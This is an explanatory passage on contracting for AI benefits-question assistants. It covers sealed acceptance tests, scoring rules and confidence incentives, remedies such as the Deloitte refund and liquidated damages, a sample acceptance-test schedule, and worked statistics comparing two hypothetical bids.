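2. The agency deposits the sealed questions, the answer key and the dated manual. The escrow holder gives every bidder a digital fingerprint of the files, so the agency can't change the key after seeing the results.
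3. After the test, each vendor sees the questions its system got wrong, under a duty of confidentiality, and may contest the marks.
4. An adjudicator whom neither side employs, and who knows the benefit rules, takes over the blind review of challenges from the agency's specialists. The adjudicator can also strike out, for all bidders, a question that falls outside the specification.

Vendors are less likely to contest every mark if the contract makes the loser of each challenge pay for it. The pass rule must also set an error limit for cases where the adjudicator strikes out questions, since 31 errors is the right limit only for 832 to 854 answers.

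Test questions that the agency discloses to a vendor have to be replaced. If Bid B's vendor sees the 30 that its system got wrong, replacing them costs the agency $480 at $16 each, which is cheap compared with a dispute over the whole contract. The other questions have already passed through the vendor's servers, so an agency that plans to reuse them for later checks should mix in new ones each time.

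## Payment, remedies and legal force

A test result has no consequences unless the contract ties a payment or remedy to it. The payment rule also affects how honestly a vendor reports its confidence.

### How the payment rule changes the figures

Under a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, a vendor gets its best expected score by reporting its true confidence. If its pay rises linearly as the score improves, reporting its true confidence also maximizes its expected pay. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) warns that a bonus for passing a threshold lacks this property.

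Suppose a test has ten questions, and the vendor believes that each of its answers has a 70% chance of being right. The table shows the vendor's expected pay under two rules.

| Payment rule | States 70% (honest) | States 80% | States 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line: $1,000 × (1 − Brier score) | $790 | $780 | $700 |
| Pass mark: $1,000 if the Brier score is at most 0.16 | $149 | $383 | $149 |

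With the pass mark, a vendor that states 70% needs nine right answers to be paid and has a 15% chance of getting them. If it states 80%, it needs only eight, and its chance rises to 38%.

The temptation is much weaker in a large test. With 1,000 such answers and a pass mark of 0.20, the honest vendor would pass about 4% of the time and the vendor that states 80% would pass about 1% of the time. A pass mark is therefore tolerable for acceptance if the test is large and good systems clear the mark comfortably.

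A prize for the best bidder is harder to fix. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters who put the chance of an event at 80% and 90%. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster thinks has a 20% chance. By stating more than 90%, the same forecaster would win whenever the event happens. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) also found that competitors should typically exaggerate. People do this in practice. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results, told the organizers that he had modeled his rivals' likely entries and searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

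Adding questions doesn't always help. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proves that a bidder who is far ahead may gain by understating its confidence. Suppose the leader is 90% sure of every outcome and its rival always states 50%, which gives the rival a Brier score of 0.25. If the leader states 90%, it wins only if more than 70% of its predictions come true. If it states 70%, it needs just over 60%. On a long test, understating hardly changes the leader's chance of winning, but the buyer gets confidence figures that are 20 points too low.

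Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honesty the strictly best strategy. They propose a lottery in which better scores earn better odds, but a public agency could hardly award a contract that way. Ranking bids by price plus the expected cost of errors and referrals leaves less room for distortion, because exaggeration then matters only if it moves an answer across the confidence threshold. Luck is also a smaller problem with two or three bidders than in the large tournaments simulated in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019), where the winner was often not among the most accurate forecasters.

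Pay that falls linearly with the Brier score encourages a vendor to report its true confidence only if the vendor cares about average pay and not about risk. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) describes an analyst who earns 100 × (1 − Brier score) for one forecast and believes a project has a 75% chance of success. Reporting 75% pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25. Reporting 50% pays 75 either way, and a sufficiently cautious analyst will prefer that. The risk mostly averages out over many answers. If a contract paid $100,000 × (1 − average Brier score) on 1,000 independent answers at 70% confidence, chance would typically move the payment by only about $600.

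### Paying for effort

A pass mark's one real advantage is that it can be better at making a vendor work hard. *Delegated Classification* (Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld, 2023) studies a client who pays for a trained model but can't see how much data the vendor used. Under a capped budget and plausible assumptions about how accuracy improves with data, the best contract pays in full above a threshold and nothing below it.

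Suppose a vendor could raise its system's accuracy from 80% to 90% by buying better data for $15,000. If the agency pays $1,000 for each percentage point, the improvement earns the vendor only $10,000, so the vendor won't buy the data. If the agency instead pays $100,000 for accuracy of at least 85% on a large test and nothing otherwise, the vendor will buy it.

Some proper scoring rules are designed to reward effort. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) finds that when payments are capped, a "V-shaped" rule does this better than the Brier score. But under Liu and Saona's version for yes-or-no events, every report on the same side of the starting belief earns the same payment. A vendor that started at 50% could state 99% instead of 70% without being paid less, so the rule would not produce usable confidence figures.

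The agency can combine the two approaches by setting a pass mark for acceptance and then paying in proportion to the score. For example, it could pay $2 for each point of the penalty score. At a 90% threshold, that score gives 1 point for a right answer, −9 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. Bid B's 580 points per 1,000 questions would earn $1,160, and Bid A would earn nothing. Each guess at 50% confidence would cost the vendor $8 on average, which would give it a reason to have the system abstain.

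Paying for results also discourages a vendor from quietly switching to a cheaper model. Sreenivas and Larson (*Contracting for LLM Delegation*, 2026) found that simple linear contracts can steer both the provider's choice of model and the effort setting. The agency still has to pay for grading, and noisy grading makes these contracts more expensive. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, 2026) suggest starting with a cheap check and paying for a detailed one only when the first result warrants it. The agency could use an AI grader first and then send selected batches to its specialists.

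Small buyers may not get such terms. According to *Teaming Up with AI* (2026), several AI providers are promoting payment by outcome, but if a few companies come to dominate the market, only buyers with enough market power will be able to negotiate it.

### The Deloitte refund

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte in December 2024 to review the computer system behind welfare compliance rules. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive, a business news site. Paoli (2025) wrote in Fortune that Deloitte's report cited academic papers that did not exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

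The department, known as DEWR, later released its correspondence. Deputy secretary Tania Rishniw wrote to Deloitte that the final payment depended on a report that "met professional quality standards", and asked for that payment of A$97,587.11 to be returned. She added that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about its use of AI. Deloitte had conceded that AI tools used to format citations and summarize a legal case had probably contributed to the errors. It corrected the report, maintained that the findings were unaffected, and refunded the payment, which was about 22% of the original contract value.

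A vague standard was enough here because nobody could defend citing a book that doesn't exist. Such a standard would be much less useful against a benefits assistant that is wrong 7% of the time when the agency had hoped for 5%. The payment schedule also helped, because the department could demand a specific sum without proving what the errors had cost it.

Wrong answers can also make the buyer liable to the public. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares and awarded the passenger C$650.88 in damages. An agency that might face such claims should ask its vendor for an indemnity, which is a promise to cover them.

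### Measurable promises and disclaimers

An agency that claims a vendor broke a promise of "reasonable efforts" has to establish what a reasonable vendor would have done and prove that this one did less, and most of the evidence is in the vendor's own files. If the contract sets an error limit instead, the agency needs only the test log and a count of the errors to show that the vendor exceeded it.

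A number in the contract is also harder to disclaim. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the sales law that nearly every American state has adopted, a factual promise about a product is an express warranty if it is part of the basis of the bargain, whether or not the seller calls it a warranty. If the specification promises at most 5% selective error, but the vendor's standard terms warn that "outputs may be inaccurate" and come "as is", a court will read the two together if it reasonably can. Otherwise, the promise overrides the disclaimer.

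The vendor's performance promise has to be in the contract. If the vendor advertises 96% accuracy in a sales brochure but the signed contract has a clause making it the entire agreement, the agency may be unable to rely on the brochure. The Uniform Commercial Code covers goods, so it is less certain to apply to an online AI service, and federal law governs federal contracts. The specification should therefore state the performance limit and take precedence over the vendor's standard terms.

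The number matters even more for services under English law, because the law generally implies only that the supplier will use reasonable care and skill, unless the contract promises more. However, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 gives some protection to a buyer on the supplier's standard terms, because the supplier can rely on an exclusion of liability only if it is reasonable.

### Acceptance, rejection and cure

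The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs US federal purchasing, is partway through a complete rewrite. The FAR Council began posting model text in 2025, and virtually every agency has adopted it through deviations, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. By September 2026, the council had begun eight of the 12 formal rulemakings. The White House's *OMB Advances Revolutionary FAR Overhaul with Formal Publication of Regulatory Changes* (2026) describes a further proposal to review the rules at least every four years. An agency signing a long contract should therefore write the terms it depends on into the contract itself.

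A measurable requirement has considerable force under Part 46 of the *FAR Overhaul*, which covers quality. Agencies must make sure that services meet the contract's requirements and, with some exceptions, must reject those that don't. No contract may prevent the government from inspecting what it buys. GSA has told its buyers to follow this text instead of the old Part 46, but the standard clauses remain unchanged.

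For commercial services, which would include many AI assistants, the government must rely on the contractor for all testing before the contractor offers the service for acceptance. This rule is better read as affecting only the timing of the agency's own sealed test, since Part 46 also directs agencies to carry out their quality checks before acceptance. A contractor might still argue that the rule prohibits the sealed test. The solicitation should schedule the test after the contractor offers the finished system and before the agency accepts it.

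The agency may also accept a system conditionally if the vendor has to correct it by a specified date. Conditional acceptance would suit an assistant that meets the error limit but answers 78% of questions instead of the required 80%. It would not suit an assistant that exceeds the error limit, because families would get too many wrong answers until the vendor corrected it. Under Part 46, a defect is "major" if it is likely to "materially reduce the usability" of a service, so the contract should specify that exceeding the error limit is a major defect.

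Many contracts give the vendor a right to cure, which is a chance to fix a defect. To prevent unlimited retests, the contract should treat the cure period as the time before the single permitted retest.

Acceptance can also end the buyer's right to complain. Under the US government's standard clause for fixed-price supplies, unless the contract says otherwise, acceptance is final except for hidden defects, fraud or gross mistakes amounting to fraud. The contract should therefore make the vendor's error limit apply throughout the service period. Under English law, a buyer of goods can also lose the right to reject them by accepting them or keeping them too long, but may still claim damages.

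### Credits and damages

A service credit reduces the vendor's fee when the service falls short. It is simple to apply because the agency doesn't have to prove a loss, but it may cover only a small part of the loss. Suppose the agency pays $2 for each of 10,000 questions a month, and the contract gives a 10% credit if selective error exceeds 5%. Bid B's system answers 8,800 of the questions, and its selective error rises from 3.4% to 7%. The 317 extra wrong answers cost the agency about $25,300, and the credit is $2,000. If the vendor's terms make credits the "sole and exclusive remedy", the agency bears the other $23,300.

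Liquidated damages are a sum the parties agree on in advance for a particular breach. American courts generally enforce the sum if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, and refuse if it is a penalty. A charge of $80 for each wrong answer above the limit would be easy to defend if the agency's records support that figure. A flat charge of $250,000 for any month with an error rate above 5% would be hard to defend, because the vendor would owe the same amount for one excess error as for 500.

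The vendor will also care how the agency counts errors. If specialists audit 100 of the 8,800 monthly answers, each error they find stands for 88, so one disputed mark could change the damages by $7,040. Calculating damages from a larger sample, or from several months of audits together, would be fairer.

Federal agencies have less freedom to set liquidated damages. The codified rule, *11.501 Policy*, requires them to be a "reasonable forecast of just compensation" for late delivery or late performance, and the loss must be difficult to estimate accurately or prove. The rule distinguishes liquidated damages from negative performance incentives, so a fee reduction for wrong answers belongs under the separate rules on incentives. Part 11 of the *FAR Overhaul* places liquidated damages in Subpart 11.4.

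Damages for lateness are still useful if the contract defines delivery as passing the acceptance test. Without the assistant, specialists would handle all 10,000 questions for $80,000 a month. With Bid B's system, errors and referrals would cost $33,600 a month and the fee would add $20,000. Each month of delay therefore costs the agency $26,400, which supports a charge of about $880 a day until the system passes.

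The English rule is more generous to the buyer. Since *Cavendish Square v Makdessi* (UK Supreme Court, 2015), courts have asked whether the sum is out of all proportion to the buyer's legitimate interest in performance. An agency could point to its interest in protecting families' benefits, which goes beyond its own costs, but it should still record how it chose the figure.

### Labeling a requirement material

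Vought told agencies to label the federal AI requirements "material to eligibility and payment". That label bears on liability under the False Claims Act as well as on termination. The Act penalizes anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money, and "knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. A violator owes up to three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim, and a whistleblower who sues on the government's behalf can receive a share.

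A vendor could be liable under the False Claims Act if it deletes failed audits from the log, certifies that selective error is 3.4%, and sends an invoice. If a court puts the government's loss at $200,000, the vendor could owe three times that amount, or $600,000, before penalties. A vendor that certifies a rate it never measured also takes a serious risk, but exceeding an error limit is not fraud by itself. The Act can also cover a state agency's purchases when federal money pays part of the cost.

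In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the US Supreme Court held that calling a requirement a condition of payment is relevant to whether it is material, but doesn't automatically settle the question. If the government regularly pays in full while knowing about violations, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. An agency that finds excess errors should therefore object in writing, and withhold money if the contract allows it.

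Honest vendors have reason to prefer a numerical requirement. If the contract makes a duty to "acknowledge uncertainty" material, a vendor can't be sure its invoices are accurate. With an error limit and a fixed test, it can check whether it has met the requirement before billing.

English law has no direct equivalent to the False Claims Act, though a buyer can sue over a false statement that led it to sign. The more useful label in an English contract is "condition", which means a term so important that any breach normally lets the buyer end the contract. Breach of a "warranty", in the narrow English sense, leads only to damages. Courts look beyond the label, so the contract should state directly which failures allow termination.

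### When the seller is a reseller

Federal agencies often buy AI through a reseller that can't retrain the model and may know little about how its developer built it. Vought acknowledged that what such a seller can disclose or change depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate, and told agencies to take this into account.

A reseller that promises an error limit is bound by it even if the model's developer causes the failure. This is harsh but often reasonable, because the reseller usually controls the confidence threshold, the document search and the choice of model. If a new model makes more mistakes, the reseller can make the system abstain more often or replace the model. But either change may push coverage below the minimum, and a small reseller may be unable to pay for a large failure.

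The agency would be better protected if the developer made a promise too. The Energy Department's clause requires the contractor to explain on request how it modified another company's model, and to pass the clause's terms down to subcontractors at every tier. Passing terms down doesn't necessarily let the agency sue the developer, because they have no contract with each other. A separate guarantee signed by the developer would solve this. In England, the reseller's contract with the developer can also give the agency enforceable rights under the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999.

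If the developer refuses, the agency should hold the reseller responsible for the complete system's results and ask for the right to end the contract without a fee if the developer's changes make the error limits unattainable. If the reseller won't accept any error limit either, the agency would bear a risk that both companies have refused.

### Publishing the method and sealing the questions

US law generally requires a federal solicitation to state the significant factors the agency will use to judge bids and their relative importance. Vought also noted that agencies may use vendors' AI disclosures to compare offers if the solicitation includes relevant evaluation factors. An agency that said it would judge bids on price, selective error and coverage couldn't then reject one because the system's answers were too long. The losing bidder could protest that the agency had used an unstated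 factor.

These rules don't require the agency to publish the questions, so it can preregister its method, as suggested earlier, and keep the test secret. *Delegating Data Collection in Decentralized Machine Learning* (2023) uses the same arrangement. The buyer publishes how much it will pay for each level of test accuracy and commits to a test set that the vendor can't see.

The British rules are similar. The Procurement Act 2023 requires award criteria to be clear, measurable and specific, and the public body must describe how it will assess bids against them. It must also give bidders a summary of their assessment before it announces the award. A score alone would be hard to defend, so the summary should give the number of correct answers, wrong answers and unanswered questions for each kind of case.

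In the United States, a proposed rewrite of FAR Part 33 would let protesters in some agency-level reviews receive a redacted copy of the final technical evaluation, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. An agency that plans to reuse its sealed questions should keep their text in a separate annex, so that it can release the scores and reasoning without revealing the questions.

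## A sample contract schedule applied to two bids

The schedule below is an illustration, not legal advice. It attaches to a main contract, as the European Commission's model clauses (2025) do, and could serve as the acceptance testing schedule that the Society for Computers and Law (2023) leaves blank. The benefits agency publishes it with the solicitation, following advice from AGS, the Australian government's legal service, that AI buyers specify the testing method in their statement of requirement. Both bidders take the same test, and the winner's result counts as its acceptance test if the winner delivers the version it submitted.

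### The schedule

> 1. Definitions. A Routine Case depends on one eligibility rule that has not changed in the past 12 months. Every other case is a Complex Case. An Answer is a reply that gives a caseworker a result to act on. Abstentions, policy refusals, hedged non-answers, requests for facts already given, time-outs and error messages are not Answers. Selective Error is the number of wrong Answers divided by the number of Answers. Coverage is the number of Answers divided by the number of answerable questions.

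Policy experts working with Vals AI found that models struggled when rules interacted or had recently changed, so the definition of a complex case uses both factors. The agency labels each case before the test, which prevents later arguments about which category an error belongs in.

> 2. Confidence. For every question, the System must log its best answer, the probability that it is right, and whether the System gave or withheld it. Software outside the model must withhold any answer with a probability below 90%. The Vendor must deposit the method and settings before the test and must not change them during it.

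The 90% comes from the agency's costs of $80 for a wrong answer and $8 for a referral. The vendor may use any method to produce the probability.

> 3. Sealed test. The Agency will draw 1,000 answerable questions at random from the past year's caseload, exactly as caseworkers typed them. Two specialists will answer each question separately, using the dated manual. A neutral Escrow Holder will keep the questions and answers and run the test once, through the service that caseworkers will use. The Vendor will receive 300 other graded questions for practice. The Vendor must not keep the test questions or train on them.

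The wording matters because the Nava chatbot that Gosciak and colleagues tested correctly answered 85% of a set of multiple-choice questions but only 76% of the same questions in free-text form.

> 4. Limits. (a) Selective Error must be at most 5% overall. (b) Selective Error must be at most 10% on Complex Cases. (c) Coverage must be at least 80%. (d) The Brier score over the best answers to all questions must be lower than that of a constant forecast equal to the System's own accuracy. (e) At least 80% of the best answers must be right.

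The agency can check these limits by counting, unlike the duty to "acknowledge uncertainty" in Vought's memorandum. Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* warns that unrealistic demands on accuracy can prolong negotiations or make them fail, so the agency should try the limits on a pilot system first.

> 5. Pass rule. The System meets limits (a) and (b) if the exact one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is no higher than the limit. Using one-sided 95% lower confidence bounds, it meets (c) if the bound on its Coverage is at least 80%, (d) if the bound on its improvement in Brier score is above zero, and (e) if the bound on its accuracy is at least 80%. If it meets every limit except (b), the Agency may accept it for Routine Cases only, provided the upper bound on Selective Error in those cases is at most 5%.

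This has precedent in instrument testing, where NIST (2020) describes pass-or-fail decisions based on confidence bounds. Partial acceptance is the agency's choice because it sends more work to the specialists.

> 6. Retest. A System that fails any limit may take one retest on fresh questions within 60 days, at the Vendor's expense. The retest uses 97.5% bounds. If the Agency has accepted the System for Routine Cases, the retest consists of 850 Complex Cases and applies limit (b) only. Every test counts once it starts.

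With the stricter bound, a system exactly at an error limit has about a 7% chance of meeting that limit in at least one of the two tests, compared with almost 10% if both tests used a 95% bound. An agency that wants to keep the chance at 5% should use a 97.5% bound in both tests.

> 7. Disputes over the answer key. The Vendor may contest a mark within ten working days by citing the manual in force on the test date. An independent Adjudicator will decide without knowing which system gave the answer. The manual prevails over every other source. Corrections apply to all bidders, and the loser of each challenge pays for it. If the Adjudicator removes a question, the Agency will recalculate the bounds.

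The contract has to specify whose reading of the rules counts. Propel's *Beyond Average* shows how each of five invented food-benefit cases looks to a legal aid attorney, an eligibility worker and a program director.

> 8. Changes. The Vendor must not change the model version, instructions, search index, filters, confidence method or threshold without the Agency's written consent. The Agency may test the new version first, at the Vendor's expense. The Vendor must report an unapproved change within 72 hours of discovering it. The Agency will give 30 days' notice of a new eligibility rule. From the day the rule takes effect, the System must refer every affected question until the Vendor shows that the System applies the rule.

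The 72 hours match the time GSA's final clause gives contractors to report a material violation, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

> 9. Monitoring. Each month the Agency will grade 100 randomly chosen Answers, with the same proportions of Routine and Complex Cases as the Answers in the test. If 8 or more are wrong, it will grade another 400. The Vendor is in breach if 28 or more of those 400 are wrong.

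The burden of proof is now on the agency. A system with a true error rate of 5% would reach 28 errors slightly less than 5% of the time, and a system with a true rate of 7% would do so about half the time. Shumaker's *The AI Benchmark*, a law firm's drafting advice, covers whether tests happen before acceptance, at scheduled times or after a trigger. This contract schedule uses all three.

> 10. Remedies. The Agency owes nothing until it accepts the System, and then pays only for the kinds of case it has accepted. For each month in breach, the Vendor must pay $80 for each wrong Answer beyond 5% of Answers, as estimated from the 400 graded Answers. It must also correct the System within 30 days. If it does not, or if it commits a second breach within 12 months, the Agency may end the contract without a fee. The Agency may suspend use at any time, and may end the contract at once if the Vendor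 conceals a test or alters a log.

The $80 is the agency's estimate of its average loss. If the system gave 7,300 answers in a month and its error rate, estimated from the sample, was 7%, the vendor would owe 146 × $80 = $11,680.

### The results

Suppose 750 of the 1,000 questions are routine and 250 are complex. Bid A answers all 1,000 and gets 100 wrong. Bid B answers 730 routine questions and gets 16 wrong, and answers 150 complex ones and gets 14 wrong. As before, A states 99% confidence every time, while B states 97% on the 880 questions it answers and 42% on the 120 it refers. Of the 120 answers B withholds, 50 are right.

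For x wrong answers out of n, the upper bound is the error rate at which the earlier formula for P(pass), with c = x, gives 5%. In a spreadsheet, this is BETA.INV(0.95, x + 1, n − x). Scholz (2007) derives such bounds and explains that they are exact in the sense that they hold at least as often as stated, even in the worst case. The agency can check its software against a worked example in a NIST statistics handbook, where 4 defects in 20 items give a two-sided 90% interval of 7.1% to 40.1%. The upper end, 40.1%, is the one-sided 95% bound.

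| Limit | Bid A | Bid B |
|---|---|---|
| Error overall: upper bound at most 5% | 10.0%, bound 11.7%: fails | 3.4%, bound 4.6%: passes |
| Error on complex cases: upper bound at most 10% | Already failed | 9.3%, bound 14.2%: fails |
| Coverage: lower bound at least 80% | 100%, bound 99.7%: passes | 88%, bound 86.2%: passes |
| Brier score: below the base-rate forecast's 0.090 | 0.098: fails | 0.058: passes |
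| Best answers right: lower bound at least 80% | 90%, bound 88.3%: passes | 90%, bound 88.3%: passes |

Bid A fails by a wide margin, since a system that gives 1,000 answers may get at most 38 wrong. Its vendor may take the retest, but turning on abstention won't help while the system reports 99% confidence for every answer.

B's improvement in Brier score is 0.032, with a lower bound of 0.022, so it is unlikely to be due to luck. B could have made 33 errors overall and still passed. On complex cases, though, it was allowed only 8 errors in 150 answers and made 14. It also stated 97% confidence in those answers when about 91% were right. This overconfidence does not show in the overall figures.

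On routine cases, B's error rate is 2.2%, with an upper bound of 3.3%, so the agency can accept B for those cases and send complex ones to specialists. The specialists would then get 270 of every 1,000 questions instead of 120. They would get only 200 from a system that just met the coverage limit, so the agency must first check that they have time.

The restriction otherwise costs the agency little. Per 1,000 questions, B's 14 wrong answers on complex cases would cost $1,120, while referring the 150 complex cases it would have answered costs $1,200. Letting B answer them would save $80, but the agency would pay $500 in fees to send it all 250 complex cases at $2 each. The comparison depends heavily on the price of a referral. If a complex case takes a specialist twice as long and costs $16, B's answers would save $1,280, well above the $500 in fees.

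The 2026 paper *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* describes a similar way of extending trust in stages. A small model passes every query to a larger one until there are enough graded cases to support an error guarantee. On one dataset, the small model could answer 62% of queries under the guarantee after about 150 graded cases, and over 92% after more than 400. On a harder dataset it could answer only 14.4%, so more grading might not get B's system accepted for complex cases either.

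B's vendor can retest its system once, on 850 new complex cases. If the system again answers about 60% of them, it will give roughly 500 answers, of which at most 36 may be wrong. A system with a true error rate of 6% would pass about nine times in ten, while one still at 9.3% would pass about once in 18. The answer key would cost the vendor $13,600. If the system passes and the agency sends 10,000 questions a month, the vendor would earn that back in about three months of fees on complex cases, so a retest is worth paying for only if the system has improved.

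The vendor could improve its bid by raising the threshold for complex cases, but if it tries several thresholds, it should allow for the chance that one passes by luck. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* tries 101 thresholds and divides the permitted 5% risk of a false pass among them. By that method, the vendor would need 149 right answers in a row on its practice questions to support a 5% error limit, instead of the 59 needed for a single threshold.

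### The verdict under measured rates

If the contract compared the measured rates with the limits, A would still fail, but B would pass everything, because 3.4% is below 5% and 9.3% is below 10%. The agency would then have to accept B for complex cases too.

B's vendor could fairly argue that this is the right result. The best estimate of B's error rate on complex cases is within the limit, and the test was too small to give B much chance of proving that the true rate is too. Even a system with a true error rate of 6% would make 8 or fewer errors in 150 answers only 45% of the time. If B's true rate is 9.3%, a 90% chance of proving that it is below 10% would require nearly 17,000 answered complex cases. The agency could have reduced the problem by drawing extra complex cases at the start and weighting the results.

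But a system that gets 12% of complex cases wrong would also pass the measured-rate rule about 27% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the upper-bound rule. With referrals at $8, the upper bound is clearly the better rule, because the agency gives up only $80 per 1,000 questions, before the fee, to avoid 14 wrong answers about families' benefits. If complex referrals cost $16 and the specialists were already overloaded, the agency could reasonably use the measured rate for complex cases and watch them closely after launch.

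### What the test costs

The estimate below assumes that a specialist costs $48 an hour with overheads, which gives the $8 for ten minutes used throughout. The hourly rate is within the $40 to $60 that *DLawBench* (2026) paid legal experts to validate a test of legal consultations. The estimate excludes the escrow holder's fee, legal advice and computing.

| Task | Assumption | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
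| Remove names and label cases | 1,000 questions, 3 minutes each | 50 | $2,400 |
| Write the answer key | 1,000 questions, 2 specialists, 10 minutes each | 333 | $16,000 |
| Settle disagreements | 100 questions, 15 minutes each | 25 | $1,200 |
| Answer the practice questions | 300 questions, 2 specialists, 10 minutes each | 100 | $4,800 |
| Grade both bids | 2,000 best answers, 2 minutes each | 67 | $3,200 |
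| Hear challenges | 40 marks, 30 minutes each | 20 | $960 |
| Total | | 595 | $28,560 |

The ten-minute estimate is the least certain assumption. *MRMR* (2025), a test of expert-level document search, reports 10 minutes to annotate a question and 4 to validate it. Legal experts working on *KoBLEX* (2025) needed about 2 minutes per item, but they were revising or evaluating answers that a model had drafted. The complex legal problems in *PLawBench* (2026) took an average of three hours each. If each specialist needed three hours for each of the 250 complex questions, the cost would rise by $68,000.

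The three minutes for labeling seem to be enough. For *LexPilot* (2026), two experts each checked 800 legal consultations for missing facts in 15 hours, or just over a minute per consultation. The agency could save time by letting the second specialist see the first one's answer, but the second might then just agree with it. *Legal-DC* (2026), a set of questions about legal documents, kept its second review blind to avoid this bias.

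An agency with 10,000 questions a month would recover the cost of the test in the first month. If it accepted B for routine cases, errors and referrals would cost $34,400 a month and the fee would be $15,000. The total is $30,600 less than the $80,000 cost of using specialists alone.

### A version for a small buyer

A county with 500 questions a month would save only $1,530 a month at the same rates, so the full test would take 19 months to pay for itself. It could use a much shorter schedule:

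> The System will handle Routine Cases only. The Agency will test it on 200 questions that the Vendor has not seen. The System passes if it gives at least 181 Answers and at most 4 are wrong. It may take one retest on new questions. The Vendor must log every reply and must not change the System without consent. The Agency may end the contract on 30 days' notice without a fee.

This version sends all complex cases to staff, so it needs no limit on them. It also omits the Brier score, because the error limit and the minimum number of answers directly test whether the system refers the right questions. A right to leave the contract replaces damages, and the county keeps the questions itself instead of paying an escrow holder. If a second specialist checks the first one's answers at 4 minutes each, the answer key and the grading take about 53 hours and cost $2,560.

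The smaller test rejects more good systems. Four errors in 181 answers still give an upper bound just under 5%, but a system as good as B on routine cases would pass only 58% of the time, or 82% with the retest. If a vendor refuses to bid on those terms, the county could pay for more questions or share a test with its neighbors. It shouldn't drop the sealed questions or the minimum number of answers, because if either were missing, a vendor could pass with a bad system.

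Software can reduce the remaining work. Propel's *Building a SNAP LLM eval* shows how a benefits expert can write test questions in a spreadsheet and run them on several models with one command. The simplest automatic check looks for the right amount in the reply, but it would also accept a reply that gives two amounts, such as "$25, or $60 if the full fare counts". A language model can grade more flexibly. RAND found that a model given a single rubric sometimes matched or beat nonexpert human graders at less than a thousandth of their cost. For food-benefit questions, however, the best AI grader Vals AI tried agreed with experts on only 80.6% of criteria. With a limit of 4 errors, a single wrong mark can decide the result, so a specialist should still read all 200 replies.

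A local government could use the GovAI Coalition's template vendor agreement as the main contract and attach the short schedule to it. The template is on Open Contracting Partnership's list of free contract models.
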